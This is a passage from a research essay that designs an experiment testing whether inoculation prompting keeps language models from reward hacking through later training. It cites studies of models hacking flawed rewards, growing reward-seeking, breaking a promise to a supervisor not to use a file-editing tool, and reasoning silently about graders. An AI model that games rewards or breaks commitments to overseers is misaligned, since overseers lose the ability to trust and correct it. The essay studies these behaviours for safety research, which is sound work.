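The most convincing evidence would come from an experiment that protects some copies of a model, leaves others unprotected, and puts them all through the same later training. Researchers have tried parts of this design separately. He et al. trained an inoculated model again on the same bad data, and Jose and Stastny compared reinforcement learning with an inoculation prompt, without one, and with the loopholes removed. No published experiment appears to combine them in a single pipeline.

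### Five versions of one model

The protected stage should be reinforcement learning on a flawed reward, because recontextualization needs answers the model writes itself. Five versions of the model would start from the same checkpoint and differ only in this stage.

| Version | Training in the protected stage | What it helps to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | Flawed reward, ordinary prompts | How much misbehavior there is to prevent |
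| Inoculated | Flawed reward, prompt that permits hacking | The effect of inoculation |
| Recontextualized | Flawed reward, answers written under a strict prompt and trained under a permissive one | The effect of recontextualization |
| Irrelevant prompt | Flawed reward, the same unrelated sentence in every prompt | How much protection comes from any change of prompt |
| Flaw removed | Corrected reward, ordinary prompts | What the developer would gain by fixing the environment |

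If the inoculated version does no better than the version trained with the irrelevant sentence, the meaning of the inoculation prompt adds no protection. The version trained without the flaw is the fairest comparison when the experimenters later test how quickly each version relearns the misbehavior.

The experimenters should choose the inoculation prompt before they see any later results. Anthropic warns in its summary of the work by Wichers and colleagues that effective prompts may be hard to select in advance. If the experimenters try ten prompts and report the one that looks most durable, its apparent durability will be partly luck.

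The versions will also learn to hack at different speeds, so a stage with a fixed number of steps could end before the unprotected version starts hacking. Each run should continue until its hacking rate levels off or it reaches a maximum length. A recontextualized model may reach that maximum without hacking much, and its low rate then counts as part of the method's effect.

### The later stages

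All five versions then go through the same four later stages, with ordinary prompts throughout:

1. Fine-tuning on harmless reasoning and conversation
2. Reinforcement learning with a reliable score
3. Reinforcement learning on a reward with the original loophole
4. Reinforcement learning on a reward with different loopholes

At the end of each stage, the experimenters also copy the model, train the copy briefly on the original loophole, and then discard it. This shows whether the harmless stages have made the model easier to corrupt, without affecting the main run.

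The reinforcement learning stages need to be long and varied enough to resemble real ones. Jose and Stastny's runs usually lasted only 24 steps. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning run in which an open-weight model made over 100 million attempts at tasks in four weeks. The model's capabilities were still improving as the company added computing power, which gives developers a reason to make such runs longer.

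The variety of training environments may matter as much as the length of training. *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to study when training favors reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what will earn reward and acts on that. In the toy model, more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to win out, and enough diversity can make up for a very low initial chance of reasoning this way. If real training works similarly, inoculation could protect a model in one coding environment but fail in a pipeline with thousands of different ones.

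### What to measure after each stage

After each stage, the experimenters test every version without its training prompt (clean), with that prompt restored (wrapped), and with the kind of system prompts that companies use in products, because harmless details in those prompts can act as triggers. As a control, they test the original model, from before the protected stage, with the same questions and prompts.

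Experimenters should measure both hacking and broad misalignment in each test, and report results for individual questions as well as averages. In one experiment in *Conditional misalignment*, GPT-4o trained on a mixture of insecure code and harmless conversation gave more misaligned answers on average as the share of insecure code grew. But on some questions, misalignment peaked at an intermediate share and then fell. Six training runs per mixture confirmed that this pattern was more than noise.

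The experimenters also need to check that each version can still do its work, since a damaged model can appear well behaved. For example, He et al. tried to stop Qwen3-4B from following hints by using gradient ascent, which trains a model to make unwanted answers less likely. The model's cheating rate fell from 71.9 to 0.6 percent, the lowest of any method they tried on that model. But it answered only 0.7 percent of the questions with hints correctly, so it had stopped giving usable answers to those questions.

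### How much does a perfect score prove?

Suppose a version gives no misaligned answers in 800 attempts, the number that He and colleagues sampled at each measurement. If its true rate is p and the answers are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)⁸⁰⁰. Setting that chance to 5 percent gives the highest rate still compatible with the result at 95 percent confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/800) ≈ 0.0037, or 0.37 percent

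At that rate, a run the size of Reflection AI's would produce about 370,000 misbehaving answers that a flawed reward could reinforce. To show that the rate is below one in a million, experimenters would need about 3 million answers without a failure, and a run the size of Reflection AI's could still contain up to 100 misbehaving answers. Sampling alone therefore can't show that a model will never discover a hack in later training.

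The limit is weaker still if failures are concentrated in certain questions. Those 800 answers were 100 answers to each of eight questions. For any single question, zero failures in 100 answers is consistent with a true failure rate of up to 3 percent.

Sampling more answers from the same model also doesn't show what would happen if a developer repeated the training. Two identical runs can end very differently, so the experiment has to compare runs. The error bars in Jose and Stastny's main chart pool the test results from all the runs in a condition, so they can understate the differences between runs. Jose and Stastny recognized this problem and added a second analysis that reduces each run to one score and compares only those scores.

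With this kind of analysis, the number of runs limits how small the p-value can be, as it did in their comparison of models trained with and without documents. For two groups of equal size, the smallest possible p-value is 2 divided by the number of ways to assign the runs to the two groups, because swapping the groups gives an equally large difference.

| Runs per version | Ways to divide the runs | Lowest possible p-value |
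|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 |
| 6 | 924 | 0.002 |

Three runs per version, a common number in this research, are too few to ever reach the usual 0.05 threshold on this test. Five runs can reach it, and they leave some room for comparing the inoculated version with each of the other four. Each run has to repeat the whole pipeline, including the protected stage, because later runs that all start from one inoculated model would only measure how that model responds.

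If protection holds in five out of five training runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as 45 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Bringing that upper limit below 10 percent would take 29 runs without a failure.

### Do the losses from each stage multiply?

A developer might hope to test each stage separately and combine the results. Suppose each of four later stages keeps 90 percent of the protection that the model had when the stage began. If the losses multiply, the share left at the end is:

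0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66

For example, suppose an unprotected model misbehaves 30 percent of the time and inoculation lowers this to 3 percent, a relative protection of 90 percent. If four small losses leave 66 percent of that protection, the relative protection falls to 59 percent. With the unprotected rate still at 30 percent, the inoculated model then misbehaves about 12 percent of the time, four times as often as before the losses.

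The multiplication assumes that the fraction of protection a stage removes doesn't depend on the stages before it. This may not hold. Two similar stages might weaken the same part of the protection, so the second does little further damage. A stage of safety training might restore some of what an earlier stage removed. Relative protection can also fall because the unprotected model improves. If harmless training lowers the unprotected model's rate from 30 to 4 percent and the inoculated model's rate from 3 to 2 percent, both models are safer, but relative protection drops from 90 to 50 percent.

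Reinforcement learning poses a larger problem because small differences at the start of a run can grow. *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes this as a rich-get-richer effect.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that each step of training on a flawed reward multiplies the odds of hacking by 1.1. The odds are p / (1 − p), where p is the hacking rate. The unprotected model starts with a hacking rate of 1 percent and the inoculated model with 0.1 percent.

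| Step | Unprotected model | Inoculated model | Relative protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 percent | 0.1 percent | 90 percent |
| 40 | 31 percent | 4 percent | 86 percent |
| 70 | 89 percent | 44 percent | 50 percent |
| 100 | 99 percent | 93 percent | 6 percent |

This stage would seem to keep nearly all the protection if it ended at step 40 but destroy it if it ended at step 100, so no single percentage describes its effect. The curves are more informative because they show that the inoculated model reaches each level of hacking about 24 steps after the unprotected one. In this example, inoculation delays hacking but doesn't slow its spread once it begins.

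The experiment should record a full relearning curve for each version during re-exposure, showing how long hacking takes to appear, how fast it spreads and where it levels off. Protection that lowers the final level is much more valuable than protection that only delays hacking, because a longer training run would outlast the delay.

Real pipelines may branch rather than follow a single chain of stages. Reflection AI trained separate expert models and merged them with on-policy distillation, in which one model learns from others' judgments of its answers. If only one expert had been inoculated, a developer would have to test the merged model directly, because a sequence of percentages from successive stages can't describe the merger.

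### Measuring what reinforcement learning changes

Two recent lines of work could help explain why protection fails at a particular stage. The first measures reward-seeking, the tendency to do whatever the grader rewards. A model that hacks less after inoculation might still have become more reward-seeking, and ordinary tests would miss this whenever the grader rewards good behavior.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reveal the difference by changing what a model believes about its grader. They fine-tune two copies of a model on synthetic documents. One copy's documents say that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents reverse the two preferences. If the first copy puts finishing the task ahead of honesty more often than the second does, the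 model gives more weight to what it believes the grader rewards than to what it believes the leadership wants.

They applied this to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3. The run aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, but it needs the tool to finish a coding task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

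| Checkpoint | Grader supposedly rewards finishing the task | Grader supposedly rewards honesty | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40 percent | 24 percent | 0.7 |
| Late | 87 percent | 9 percent | 4.2 |

Højmark and colleagues compare effects in log-odds, which are ln[p / (1 − p)] for a rate p, because a rate already near 0 or 100 percent has little room to move. The late checkpoint was far more sensitive to its beliefs about the grader. They found a similar upward trend when the documents were about harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotes. Beliefs about users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law had much less effect on how the model chose among those three.

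In the proposed experiment, running the same test after each stage could show whether inoculation leaves a model more or less inclined to seek reward. Prompts that describe passing the grading script as the model's only goal might make it more inclined, because they direct attention to the grader, but this is a conjecture. Højmark and colleagues tested two models that had been trained to reward hack, though they did not set out to test inoculation. For GPT-OSS-120B, the average shift toward the grader's preferred coding style was 86 percentage points in the hacking version and 33 in the original. For Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points compared with 2.

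The method's results apply only to the kinds of task tested, and on some tasks the models seldom recalled the documents. Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three models they had trained to please a known authority. It usually identified the right authority, but the model trained to please users slightly favored the grader in three of four evaluations. Reward-seeking also may not rise in every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) looked for the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with public checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find it.

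The number of models required is another obstacle. Training five versions with five runs each, and measuring each run after the protected stage and four later ones, would produce 125 checkpoints. A single comparison of beliefs needs two fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint, or 250 in all. The full set of coding-style comparisons used 36 copies per checkpoint, which would mean 4,500 here. A realistic experiment would compare fine-tuned copies only before and after the stages with flawed rewards.

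The second line of work studies training pressures. Teun van der Weij and colleagues introduce trait selection decomposition in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). It is a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. They tested it on several training pipelines and models. Like the toy model in *Physics of RL*, the framework predicts that more varied training with the same compute favors strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking.

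Such measurements of the five versions might separate two kinds of failure that look the same in a misalignment score. The misbehavior might earn reward directly, or it might spread because it tends to accompany another trait that does. In the first case, the developer should fix the reward. In the second, a better inoculation prompt might help by weakening the connection between the two traits. Nobody has published such an analysis of an inoculated model.

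### Two safety arguments a developer could make before training

A developer who wants to rely on inoculation has to decide before the later stages begin, when the final model doesn't exist yet. They could argue for going ahead in one of two ways.

A developer can support the claim that no later stage teaches the misbehavior by auditing the later data and environments. Auditors could have a capable model try to exploit each environment's scoring, then read the highest-scoring answers and look for cases where the score doesn't match the quality of the work. If the audit finds nothing, the remaining risk is that harmless training weakens the protection, so the developer still needs evidence that the protection survives it.

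This argument depends on finding every important flaw. If auditors examine 300 randomly chosen environments and find no loophole, up to 1 percent of all environments could still have one, or 100 in a collection of 10,000. This is true even if the auditors never miss a loophole in an environment they examine. The model also makes far more attempts than any auditor and improves during training, so it may find loopholes that the auditors could not. The developer can reduce this risk by repeating the audit with checkpoints from the run, but only after training has started.

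The argument is also unavailable for stages that the developer doesn't control, such as training by other people after release.

The claim that protection survives even if a later stage teaches the unwanted behavior needs evidence from re-exposure, which audits can't supply. He and colleagues found partial protection after more training on insecure code. This is the best available result, but it gives only modest support. There is no comparable evidence for reinforcement learning.

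This second argument seems better suited to unknown flaws, because nobody has to find them first. But it assumes that protection against the tested loopholes extends to untested ones. To check this, one team could design the inoculation while another secretly prepares different loopholes for re-exposure. If the protection held for ten such loopholes, it could still fail for up to 26 percent of loopholes of the same kind. For flaws unlike any the second team thought of, the test would put no statistical limit on the failure rate.

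Relying on both arguments is better than relying on either alone, but it is easy to underestimate the combined risk. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the audit misses a serious flaw and a 30 percent chance that the protection fails when the model encounters one. Multiplying these gives a 3 percent risk, but only if the two failures are independent. They may instead share a cause, because auditors are most likely to miss subtle flaws, and general inoculation prompts have worked least well against subtle hacks in fine-tuning. If the protection fails for 80 percent of the flaws that auditors miss, the risk is 8 percent.

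Either argument would usually rest on tests of smaller models or shorter pipelines. The developer should therefore state in advance which results after each stage would show the argument was wrong, such as a rise in hacking under product prompts, and stop to investigate if any appear. Asking the model whether it still regards hacking as acceptable would not be enough, because models can state a belief that doesn't govern what they learn later.

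### What developers disclose

Anthropic has been the most open about using inoculation prompting. When MacDiarmid and colleagues published their results in 2025, the company announced that it had begun using the technique to train Claude. It recommended a mild prompt that describes the task as an unusual request in which only the grading script matters. This prompt protected the model as effectively as one that openly invited hacking, and it encouraged less hacking. Africa and Holmes noted that Anthropic has since used inoculation for later Claude models.

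The company's constitution for Claude, which Jose and Stastny describe as explicitly including inoculation prompting, is also relevant to how much outsiders can expect to learn. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith write that the document plays a crucial role in training. They promise to be open about where Claude's behavior departs from the company's intentions, including in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. They also observe that training Claude in even a narrow behavior often has broad effects on its understanding of itself, which is the reason for inoculation.

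Some 2026 system cards report how models change during training. According to Højmark and colleagues, early training snapshots of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check. In about 5 percent of sampled reinforcement learning episodes, a monitor of the model's activations found signs that the model was aware of a grader even though neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. Researchers also found that Claude Fable 5 internally represents easy-to-hack environments differently from harder ones. These differences grew during training, as did unspoken reasoning about graders.

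Anthropic can measure relevant traits at several points in a production run. But the accounts of its system cards considered here include no results for an inoculated model across successive stages, and no comparison with an uninoculated one. Reflection AI's report on Beam covers safety training and an outside test for reward hacking before release, but a test of the finished model can't show which stage helped or harmed it.

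A company could make its use of inoculation much easier to assess without publishing its training data. It would need to disclose which stages used a protective prompt, whether later stages trained on similar tasks without it, and the rates of hacking and misalignment after each stage, with and without the prompt. Training even a small production model once with inoculation and once without would provide a comparison that the public evidence lacks.
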